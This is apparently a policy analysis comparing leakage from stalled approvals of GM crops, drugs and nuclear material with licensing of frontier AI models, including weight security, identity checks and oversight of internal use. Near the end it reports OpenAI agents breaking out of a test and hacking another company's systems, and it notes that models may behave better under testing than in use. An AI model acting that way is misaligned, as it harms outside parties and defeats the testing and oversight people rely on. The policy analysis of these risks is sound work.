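How much leaks seems to depend more on whether somebody outside the official channel can supply the product, and whether the authorities go after that supplier, than on the length of the wait. Illegal Bt cotton covered more of India than legal Bt cotton for four years, while there was no known unauthorised use of Fable 5 in the 19 days it was offline. The length of the wait doesn't explain this difference very well, because LLaMA leaked within about a week, while India has stalled Bt brinjal since 2010 and nobody has found a large illegal trade in it.

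In this table, "delay" means how long users had no legal version. "Other legal supply" includes foreign sources and domestic substitutes.

| Case | Gain to users | Ease of copying | Chokepoint | Visibility of use | Punished | Delay | Other legal supply | Quality of informal supply | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bt cotton, Gujarat | Large | F1 hard, F2 easy | Seed plots | Low without a gene test | Navbharat, few growers | About 7 years | Abroad | F1 as good as legal, F2 worse | 57–74% of India's Bt cotton, 2002–05 |
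| Herbicide-tolerant cotton, India | Large | F1 hard, F2 easy | Seed plots | Moderate: spraying reveals it | A few sellers | Since 2015, with gaps | Abroad | Mixed | About 25% of cotton land |
| Bt cotton, Pakistan | Moderate | Easy | Weak: many sellers | Low | None reported | About 8 years | Abroad | Often poor | About 60% of cotton land, 2007 |
| GM soybeans, Rio Grande do Sul | Large | Very easy | Grain elevators | Moderate: quick test | Few growers | 5 years | Argentina | Mostly worked | 80–90% of the state's soybeans, 2003 |
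| GM soybeans, Romania | Large | Very easy | Register of growers | Moderate: quick test | Unclear | Open-ended from 2007 | Imported beans | Unknown | Officials found 0.3% of the 2006 area |
| Weapons-usable nuclear material | None for most people | Very hard | Reactors, enrichment plants | Low in small amounts | Some thieves | No queue | Reactor fuel | Mostly grams | 14 trafficking cases to 2018 |
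| Aircraft parts | Small | Papers easy to forge | Airlines, workshops | Low once fitted | The seller | No queue | Certified parts | Unknown | 60,234 parts in one fraud |
| ddC, United States | Possibly longer life | Fairly easy | A few makers | High: clubs were open | Clubs lost some stock | About 2 years | Trials, early access | Zero to twice the stated dose | 8,000–10,000 users, 1992 |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Moderate | Access only | OpenAI's servers | Low with a VPN | No users | 4 weeks | Other AI tools | The real service | Unknown |
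| Claude, China | Large | Access easy to resell | Accounts, payments | Low behind a reseller | Some resellers | Open-ended | Chinese models | Unreliable | Unknown |
| LLaMA weights | Large for hobbyists | Perfect copies | None after the leak | Low | None reported | About a week | Hosted models | Identical | Unknown but widespread |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Small over older models | Access only | Anthropic's servers | High to Anthropic | Nobody | 19 days | Rival models | None | None known |

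In the cases with the most leakage, users gained a lot, suppliers could multiply the product and the authorities punished few people. But the results were very different in Romania and Rio Grande do Sul, where growers had the same soybean and could copy it equally easily. Romania had a list of growers and a government with a strong reason to use it. A product that is easy to copy can apparently still be controlled.

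Twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of eight factors, especially when the factors occur together. In Italy and in the Fable case, for example, a company controlled the servers and the interruption was short. Either could explain why no lasting illegal market appeared. The Chinese case suggests that control of the servers isn't enough by itself, because a resale trade developed there under a block with no end date.

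### How soft the numbers are

The leakage column mixes shares of land with counts of people, parts and police cases, so it can't be used to rank the cases from best to worst, but some of its estimates are good enough for a rough comparison. If the figure of 2.0 million hectares of illegal Bt cotton in India in 2005 is wrong by 25% in either direction, the illegal share of Bt cotton that year was between 54% and 66%. The same error in 2006 gives a range of 25% to 36%. The drop is therefore probably real, even though the researchers had to rely on newspapers and people in the seed trade.

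Official records aren't necessarily better. Cohen's *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (1998) cites a 1979 American audit in which only 200 (22%) of the 921 pollution sources listed as compliant actually were. Heyes's *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (2000) puts the share at 3% for what seems to be the same audit. Heyes explains that regulators usually count a source as compliant until they can show otherwise. The low official figure for Romania has the same weakness, since it counts only the growers whom inspectors caught.

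Selection bias is harder to correct. Suppose ten of 100 stalled technologies leak badly, and journalists and researchers notice nine of those ten but only about one in 20 of the other 90. They will know of nine failures and four or five successes, so about two-thirds of the cases they know will be failures, although the true rate is 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why four badly leaking seed markets out of five can't be read as an 80% failure rate. The nuclear material and aircraft cases are biased the other way, since both are famous for strict control.

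### When users evade and when suppliers enter

A simple model helps to explain why delay had such different effects. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to these cases. A user considers the unapproved product when:

q·v − p − s·F > 0

Here v is the value the product adds, q is the quality of the informal version, from 0 for a fake to 1 for a perfect copy, p is the price, s is the chance of being caught, and F is the penalty. If a legal version is on sale, the result must also exceed the user's gain from buying it.

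The length of the delay doesn't appear in this formula. During a stalled approval the user has no legal version to compare, but the sum for this season is the same whether approval is one year away or ten. A supplier has to think further ahead and enters when:

π·T > K + R

An illegal supplier earns a profit of π a year for T years, pays K to set up, and faces an expected punishment of R (the chance of being caught times the penalty). Suppose an illegal seed business costs Rs 10 million to set up, faces an expected punishment of Rs 5 million and earns Rs 5 million a year, so it breaks even after three years. The supplier will stay out if the regulator approves a good, cheap legal product in two years, but could make Rs 25 million if approval takes eight.

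Delay therefore affects leakage mainly through suppliers, and it matters most when starting to supply the product is expensive. A reseller of AI access in China can start with 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, and may recover that cost even if a block lasts only a few months. The model also leaves out people who supply a product for reasons other than profit. Whoever posted LLaMA doesn't seem to have sold it, and the underground maker of ddC wanted to stop once patients had a legal source.

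T can continue after approval, because illegal suppliers can keep trading while the legal product is too expensive or too poor to win over their customers. In the Gujarat survey, 57% of Bt growers first planted Bt cotton in the 2003–04 season, more than a year after the first approval, and most Bt growers used only illegal seed. Ramaswami and colleagues report that the price of illegal seed fell later, when more approved hybrids came on sale, so it took several approvals for legal competition to reduce what illegal suppliers could charge.

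### The fine that would deter a cotton grower

The same survey helps put rough numbers into the user's formula. It recorded yields and seed costs but not the price growers received. *Farm Harvest Prices of Principal Crops in Gujarat* (2021), an official price series, gives a state average of Rs 1,879 per 100 kg of cotton in 2003–04. That is close to the government's support prices for unginned cotton that year. *Minimum Support Price of Cotton* (2005), a parliamentary answer from the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, lists these as Rs 1,725 and Rs 1,925 for two groups of varieties.

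| Compared with an ordinary hybrid, per acre | Legal Bt | Illegal F1 Bt | Illegal F2 Bt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cotton (kg) | 346 | 495 | 81 |
| Value of extra cotton (Rs) | 6,501 | 9,301 | 1,522 |
| Extra seed cost (Rs) | 880 | 539 | −117 |
| Gain before other costs (Rs) | 5,621 | 8,762 | 1,639 |

For illegal F1 seed, q·v is Rs 9,301 and the extra price is Rs 539. With a 1% chance of being caught, the fine that cancels the gain is:

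F = (9,301 − 539) ÷ 0.01 ≈ Rs 876,000 an acre

Using the two support prices instead gives a fine of Rs 800,000 to Rs 900,000. According to the answer in parliament, cotton in Gujarat returned an average of Rs 8,832 a hectare, or about Rs 3,600 an acre, after paid-out costs in 2002–03. The fine would equal roughly 245 years of that income from one acre. The actual maximum fine for using unapproved GM seed was Rs 100,000. At that maximum, and ignoring the risk of prison, inspectors would have had to catch 46% of growers to deter someone with an illegal plot of average size (5.25 acres).

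A good legal product can do more to deter illegal planting than any fine a court would realistically impose. A much smaller fine would deter a grower who could buy legal Bt seed. The advantage of illegal F1 seed over legal seed was Rs 3,141 an acre, so the fine needed falls to about Rs 314,000. That figure depends on the higher yield of illegal seed, the least certain of the survey's results. If the two kinds yielded the same, as another Gujarat survey suggested, the only advantage would be a saving of Rs 341 on seed, and a fine of Rs 34,100 would be enough.

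On these averages, growers should have preferred legal seed to illegal F2 seed by about Rs 4,000 an acre, yet F2 seed from Navbharat's hybrid covered a fifth of the cotton area. Part of the reason is that growers spent Rs 4,764 an acre on fertiliser for legal Bt cotton and Rs 1,645 for F2. Subtracting those costs shrinks the advantage of legal seed to less than Rs 900. F2 seed also cost a third as much up front, which matters to a farmer short of cash.

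People respond to more than expected fines. Cohen reports that about 75% of American pulp and paper mills complied with pollution rules in the early 1980s, although inspections were rare and fines were low. Managers may have cared about their reputation, thought compliance was right, or overestimated their chance of being caught. In Gujarat, social pressure probably encouraged farmers to break the rules, because they usually got illegal seed from other farmers.

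### Fewer people to catch

Acting against seed producers would have been much easier. The illegal cotton of 2003 covered about 620,000 acres, or roughly 118,000 fields of average size. Growing F1 seed for all of it would have taken about 930 to 2,800 acres of seed plots, at the yields of 100 to 300 kg an acre that Shah reported. Gujarat had 26,000 acres of cotton seed plots of all kinds in 2003–04, so inspecting every seed plot would have been easier than inspecting the fields.

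The producers also had less money at stake. Illegal F1 seed for one acre sold for Rs 1,148, and planting it gained the grower Rs 8,762. If inspectors caught one producer in four, a fine of about Rs 4,600 per acre's worth of seed would have offset the whole sale price, even if the seed had cost nothing to make. The fine needed to deter the grower, assuming a 1% chance of being caught, is about 190 times as large. The one-in-four chance is only a guess, but at 1% the producer's fine would still be about Rs 115,000, less than a seventh of the grower's.

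One acre of seed crop could produce enough seed for hundreds of acres, so the fine for that acre would be Rs 1 million to Rs 3 million. The legal maximum of Rs 100,000 was therefore also far too low for producers, and officials would have had to rely on prosecution and on destroying seed crops before harvest. A crackdown would also have raised the price of the remaining illegal seed and tempted new producers to enter. Ramaswami and colleagues think demand for illegal F1 seed already exceeded supply, which is partly why farmers turned to F2.

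Being able to deter growers doesn't justify deterring them. In the standard economic theory of punishment, the best fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection. In FindLaw's example, the fine for a $1,000 harm with a 25% chance of detection is $4,000. Since Navbharat's cotton did little obvious harm, a fine of Rs 876,000 an acre would have stopped growers from doing something that mostly benefited them.

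### When a stricter rule protects less

In 1979 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a regulator without the resources to enforce a rule fully should usually choose a looser one. They assumed a fixed fine for any breach, so a company complies if complying costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. A stricter standard makes the companies that still comply do more, but it also costs more to meet, so others stop complying altogether.

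Suppose three companies can take safety precautions at $10, $20 and $40 a unit, and breaking the safety standard carries a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, or $100 on average. Meeting a standard of five units would cost them $50, $100 and $200, so two companies comply and take ten units of precaution between them. Meeting a standard of six units would cost $60, $120 and $240, so only one company complies and the total falls to six.

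Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that the advice to loosen the rule may not hold when the expected penalty varies with the size of the breach, because companies that fall short still have a reason to do better. She concluded that under the American environmental laws of the time, a regulator short of resources should set stricter standards. Beeler (1990), in *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement*, also questioned the assumption of a fixed fine, because companies that break pollution limits rarely ignore them completely.

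A licence to sell or use a product fits Viscusi and Zeckhauser's case better than a pollution limit does, because someone either has approval or doesn't. A Gujarat farmer with illegal cotton got no credit for planting a refuge, and hardly anyone planted one. A developer that avoided an AI licence would likewise have less reason to run the safety tests the licence required, though it might still run some to protect its reputation.

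Removing a legal option can also increase harm. Cohen cites an estimate that banning the legal disposal of used oil to promote recycling would significantly increase illegal dumping, which is more hazardous than legal disposal. Heyes describes a model by Nowell and Shogren in which cheaper legal disposal always reduces illegal dumping, while a higher fine can increase it because companies spend more on fighting the penalty. The ddC trade ended when patients got an approved version, and the illegal share of India's Bt cotton fell the year legal seed became cheaper.

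Stricter laws also need more thorough and expensive enforcement, as Immordino and Pagano point out in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*. In their model, a well-meaning government should set stricter standards if its country is richer and looser ones if its officials are more corrupt. The same licensing rules could therefore work in one country and fail in another.

### Where AI differs from seed

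Every copy of a model's weights works perfectly, so q stays at 1 in the user's formula, but the hardware is expensive. If one holder of stolen weights spent $5 million on a rack of accelerators and shared it among 1,000 customers, the hardware would cost $5,000 per customer, before electricity. That would deter most students but not a company or a criminal group. Cheaper chips or smaller models would lower that cost.

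Hosted access is easier to control than seed, because the developer can switch it off. That protection disappears if the weights get out.

Few companies can train a frontier model, so a government would have far fewer developers to watch than India had seed producers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving the newest AI chips only to developers that accept oversight. These chips are scarce, and according to the paper, the difficulty of getting enough of them should discourage secret training. The paper cites 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a now common threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. Controlling chips this way resembles controlling the parent lines of hybrid cotton. It would do less to control existing weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

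The few developers could still evade the rules. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows ideas from banking regulation, warns that strict rules may push work underground. If tougher requirements begin at a certain level of capability, laboratories may race to pass that level early or hide their progress. The paper does not estimate how often this would happen. Hidden use inside a laboratory would be harder to notice than a new product on sale, since there would be no customers to talk about it.

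If a licence doesn't cover open-weight models, users have a lawful alternative, which Indian growers who wanted herbicide-tolerant cotton did not. The gain from evasion in the user's formula is then only the difference between the blocked model and the best open one. If the open model is only a few months behind, most people have little reason to break the law, so leakage could be very low even if the licence did little for safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) similarly argues that strict and broad British rules might deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without reducing the global risk much.

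The amount of harm from one leak may be the most important difference. An extra acre of illegal Bt cotton mattered little to anyone but its grower, so the share of land was a sensible measure of leakage. A share would be a poor measure for plutonium, because 8 kg could be enough for a bomb but is only 0.0014% of the world's 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. A stolen frontier model might do comparable damage if it gave a capable attacker something that lawful models could not, though no known leak has done so.

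Fines are of little use against a harm that large. If a theft caused $1 billion of damage and the thief had a 10% chance of being caught, the fine under the standard formula would be $10 billion. Heyes notes that offenders can't pay more than they own, and hardly any thief has $10 billion. A foreign government might have it, but would be unlikely to pay.

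## Designing an AI licence that users stay inside

No fine could compensate for the damage from the worst leaks, so a licence for frontier AI would have to prevent them. As of early December 2026, the US Congress has three serious proposals for regulating frontier models, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee testing of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

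| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | New Senate bill | House discussion draft | Revised House bill |
| Condition for release | Government approval | Government safety standards, with a power to block release | No binding federal standards, but a power to block dangerous models |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations |

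Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that would require a licence for every advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An earlier bill would have kept advanced systems out of interstate commerce until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

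The SAFE draft's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft today and open-weight models stayed six months behind the frontier, anyone could download a model as good as today's best closed one a year before most of the rules began.

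Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after a 269-page discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version covered developers that spend heavily on AI research, a limit its sponsors said would spare smaller companies the paperwork (Office of Congressman Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Spending is easier to check than a model's abilities, but a spending threshold could miss a company that spends little because it distils someone else's model. Trahan now has a revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

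The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no deadline for the regulator's decisions and no special rules for open-weight or foreign models. Judging by the seed and drug cases, those details would affect leakage at least as much as who runs the tests.

### What approval takes for granted

Drug approval works partly because of conditions the FDA did not create alone. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval needs a product the regulator can define, risks that tests can measure, companies whose work the regulator can observe, and bans it can enforce. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

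An approved drug remains the same molecule, but an AI model can change after approval. Its developer or a customer can fine-tune it (retrain it on new examples) or connect it to tools, and either step can make it more dangerous. It is also hard to decide what counts as a separate product, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. A regulator could license the weights and safeguards together and require a new review whenever either changed substantially. But if small changes counted as substantial, routine updates would have to wait for review. India had the same problem when it reviewed each cotton hybrid separately.

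Drug approval fits AI worst when it comes to measuring risk, which Carpenter and Ezell consider perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug testers know from experience to look for liver damage, and they can estimate how often it happens from large numbers of patients. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe that has never occurred. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. American regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before 2008, but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better during a test than in use.

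Some abilities are easier to test than others. For example, an evaluator can give a model a practice network, see whether it breaks in, and then repeat the test. A licence based only on such abilities would rest on better evidence, but it would ignore dangers that nobody yet knows how to test.

AI comes closer to meeting the condition that regulators can observe companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. But regulators can know who the developers are without knowing what their tests found. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI has nothing comparable. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish promised research once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that the makers had completed only 26 of 85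 promised follow-up studies five years later.

Whether a government can enforce a ban depends mostly on who holds the weights. The US government had Fable 5 switched off within hours, but it could not have recalled the weights if they had been published. The number of developers may also grow. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a $400 million training run would cost $50 million after three years, and many more organisations could afford it.

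Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, though they say policy could create them. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. They suggest that regulators could learn what to test by starting with lighter rules, such as reporting duties, but acknowledge that the worst harm might come before the regulator has learned enough to prevent it.

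### Supporters and opponents

Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for considering licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), arguing that voluntary standards would not be enough and naming licensing as one way to make developers comply. OpenAI was openly calling for licences at about that time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but governments then turned towards asking developers to publish their own safety plans.

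Support for compulsory testing has since revived. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for national rules that would include evaluations before deployment, as Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). The same month a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). OpenAI may have mixed motives, since a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a new rival can.

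The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, opposes pre-approval, as do several libertarian groups. Carpenter and Ezell say the libertarians prefer self-regulation, professional duties of care and lawsuits. They reply that many industries have these as well as approval, so the merits of these measures do not rule out approval. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for a harm larger than the developer's assets. The opponents' argument about delay is stronger, because a licence that keeps a useful and safe model off the market harms the people who would have used it.

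### Decision deadlines

A deadline gives buyers a reason to wait and gives illegal suppliers less time to recover their costs. It also affects substitution, because the lawful alternatives improve while the regulator deliberates. If a new model is g months ahead of the best lawful alternative and the review takes D months:

lead left at approval = g − D

If a model has a six-month lead over the alternative and review takes one month, the licensed model is the best lawful choice for five months. If review takes eight months, the alternative overtakes it two months before approval. The review deadline therefore has to be short compared with the gap between models. A year would be quick for a GM crop but probably far too long for an AI model.

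A regulator can meet a legal deadline only if it has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and the regulator has three teams that each take two months to review a model. The teams can finish 18 reviews a year but receive 20. After three years, six models are waiting and a new applicant waits an extra four months. A fourth team would clear the backlog, and application fees could pay for that team, as they paid for more reviewers at the FDA.

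The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Automatic approval would let a model through because the regulator was short of staff, and automatic refusal would recreate the stalled approval. A better rule might allow one short extension, with published reasons, and then require a named official to decide. Time spent waiting for a developer's test results should not count towards the deadline, or developers would gain by withholding them.

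A hurried reviewer may miss a safety problem. The power to suspend a model later reduces this risk for hosted models but does very little for published weights.

### Early access for vetted users

Developers could supply a model to a few users while the regulator is still reviewing it, as drug companies supplied unapproved drugs to AIDS patients who had no other treatment. These users might include hospitals, software companies fixing security flaws, and researchers testing the model. They would have legal access to it, and their experience would give the regulator evidence that a laboratory test could not.

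Staged access reduces evasion only if it reaches the people who would otherwise evade. Roche's early ddC programmes excluded many of the patients who then bought the bootleg version. Most ordinary AI customers would also be outside the programme, but they would probably switch to a lawful alternative, such as last year's model or a rival's. Giving foreign partners access might also discourage governments from looking for another supplier, which several did in June.

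Each person given access could cause a leak, as Meta found with LLaMA and Anthropic with Mythos Preview. Early users should therefore get hosted access, with limits on how much they can extract, and never the model weights. If officials choose the customers, as they did for GPT-5.6, they may also show favouritism. Published criteria would make it easier for a rejected hospital or company to appeal.

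### Duties on developers and cloud companies

The seed cases suggest putting the main duties on suppliers. For frontier AI, these are the handful of developers who would apply for licences, report tests and answer for violations. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with so few developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. The SAFE draft uses government testing, while the other two bills rely on outside organisations.

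Cloud companies could report very large training runs to the regulator and refuse to host unlicensed frontier models for paying customers. Refusing to host would also block some stolen or foreign models, because a commercial service needs a lot of hardware. It would not stop someone from running a smaller model on their own equipment.

To discourage relocation, the licensing requirement should cover companies that sell in the United States as well as those with laboratories there. If a company needed approval to serve American customers from anywhere, it could not avoid the requirement by moving its researchers abroad. It might still move to avoid rules on training or internal use, which an American regulator would find harder to check in another country.

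The rule's main safety weakness is that it misses companies that deploy another developer's model. Carpenter and Ezell note that these companies may change the model's safeguards yet lack the expertise, money and inside information to test it as thoroughly as the developer could. Treating every such company as a developer would give the regulator more applications than it could handle. A narrower duty could apply to those that remove safeguards or substantially increase a dangerous ability.

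### Security for the weights

Carpenter and Ezell observe that an unapproved drug usually does little harm on a company's shelf, because nobody is likely to seize it and use it for something else. An AI model may be well worth stealing before it is approved, so security rules have to begin during training, long before the developer applies for a release licence.

The required security level could rise with the model's abilities. Requiring SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, would amount to a ban today, because observers place even the leading laboratories at about SL3 or below. Some developers might then move to a country with weaker requirements. Phasing in the requirements on set dates would avoid that, but would leave the models vulnerable to foreign governments in the meantime.

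Better security reduces evasion through stolen copies but not through lawful substitutes, and rate limits on customers' accounts would do more than security to limit distillation. Security can also conflict with testing, because outside testers learn more with deep access to a model, while security staff want fewer people to have that access. Letting testers work on the developer's premises would ease this conflict, though the developer would still have to vet them.

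### Identity checks

An account tied to a real person is harder to replace after a ban, but identity checks at sign-up also turn honest people away. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 10,000 intend serious misuse, and a check blocks 90% of those and 1% of everyone else. It would block 9,000 dangerous users and 99,900 harmless ones, so about 92% of the people blocked would be harmless.

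Now suppose the developer checks only the 100,000 users who ask for the most sensitive abilities, and 5,000 of them are dangerous. The same check would stop 4,500 dangerous users and 950 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and real checks may be much less accurate, but the example shows why a licence might require light checks on ordinary use and strict ones for abilities such as advanced hacking tools.

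Resellers can defeat both kinds of check, as they already do in China. A licence could forbid unauthorised resale and require payment companies to close resellers' accounts. Strict checks will still push some privacy-minded customers towards open-weight models. Overly strict checks therefore carry a safety risk, because the developer can no longer monitor the customers who leave.

### Recognising other countries' approvals

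If every country ran its own full review, a developer might release first wherever approval came soonest, and users elsewhere would have a reason to use a VPN to get that version. Mutual recognition, which countries already practise with aircraft certificates, would let one set of tests support decisions in several countries. That would shorten the wait and give developers less reason to relocate.

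Trager and colleagues (2023) went further and proposed an international body that would certify countries instead of individual companies. To qualify, a country would have to regulate its AI developers to an agreed standard. Members could refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified countries or to import products that depended on those countries' AI. A developer that moved to a country with lax rules would then lose foreign customers and hardware. This resembles the nuclear bargain, in which countries get reactors in return for accepting inspections.

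The plan would work only if most of the important markets joined. Exclusion would hurt China less than a small country, because China has a large home market. Inspectors would also have to judge whether a member enforced its rules, and a government that valued its AI companies might be tempted to treat them leniently.

Carpenter and Ezell think common minimum rules matter more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model can spread across borders. They also warn that strict uniformity would stop countries from learning from each other's experiments. If governments recognised shared tests but each could still refuse a model, some of that experimentation would continue. A second regulator could also review the decision when the first had made a mistake, as Europe's regulator did after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

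### Open-weight releases

The review has to happen before release, because nobody can recall published weights. Evaluators should test the version the developer plans to publish, then fine-tune it to remove its refusals and measure what it can do, because some people who download the model will remove them too. Carpenter and Ezell mention research on making models resist such changes, but leave open how much it will help.

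An American rule would control only part of the supply. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is already public, and many American companies use Chinese models. If the United States held back only its own open-weight models, users would switch to foreign ones, and American regulators would have less influence over what they used. A government could forbid cloud companies from hosting unlicensed foreign models, and most large businesses would probably obey, but individuals could still download the files.

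A more modest rule would exempt open-weight models that add little to the dangerous abilities people can already download. Reviewers could then concentrate on releases that add more, and users would have fewer reasons to evade the rule. But the exemption would widen whenever a foreign developer published a more dangerous open-weight model. Only agreement with the countries where those developers work could prevent this, which makes open weights the hardest part of the licence to design.

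### Use inside the company before release

A licence required only for release leaves a gap, because a developer can still use the model internally. If it finishes a model in January and gets approval in September, its staff may have had eight months to use the model for software, research or building the next model. A slow review lengthens that period, and could leave the public with an older model while the developer uses the new one to build its successor.

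In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company's systems. A bill proposed soon afterwards would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). That power helps only after somebody notices a problem, and no outside customers see what a model does inside a laboratory.

The SAFE draft addresses the gap by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The coalition behind the ARI letter also wants more examination before internal deployment. The Office of Congressman Whitesides describes a milder bill, under which CAISI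 would monitor how well AI systems develop their successors.

Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor the company hires and pays is less independent than a government examiner, but could start work years before a new agency was fully staffed.

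Requiring approval for every internal experiment would be unworkable, since researchers may run hundreds of versions in a week. A licence could instead require approval when a developer gives a model access to the internet, lets it change important code or sets it to work on its successor with little supervision. Developers would have an incentive to describe such uses as experiments, so evaluators would need access to their computer logs as well as their reports. Employees who revealed a hidden use would need protection.

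### Does leakage make a licence pointless?

Some people will get round any licence. That is a reason to reject it only if the licence makes things worse overall. Let h be the average harm from each use of a model without a licence, a the harm from a use inside the approved channel, and b the harm from a use outside it. If the total amount of use stays the same, a licence reduces harm as long as leakage L satisfies:

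L < (h − a) ÷ (b − a)

Suppose the harm per use before the rule, h, is 10, and approval cuts it to 4. If leaked use is no more harmful than use was before the rule, the harm per leaked use, b, is also 10, and the licence reduces harm at any leakage below 100%. If going underground makes each use more harmful, so that b is 16, the licence reduces harm only when leakage is below 50%. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, but the unreliable doses in bootleg ddC and the resellers that insert malicious code both suggest that b can be higher than h.

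Where one theft could cause a disaster, as with plutonium, a licence is useful if it makes that theft less likely, however many ordinary users evade it. Averages are therefore the wrong way to judge such a licence. Security rules could make theft less likely even if the approval process itself achieved little.

Substitution is a stronger argument against licensing than evasion is. If foreign developers can lawfully sell equally capable models without review, an American licence delays American products and removes little danger. This is a reason to cover foreign models sold in the country or limit the licence to abilities that the substitutes lack, and to avoid slow reviews of models that add nothing new. Guarding weights and examining internal use are still worthwhile, because foreign chatbots replace neither safeguard.

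Waiting to regulate could also make unlicensed spread harder to control, because a ban does more damage once many people depend on the product, as Brazil found with soybeans.
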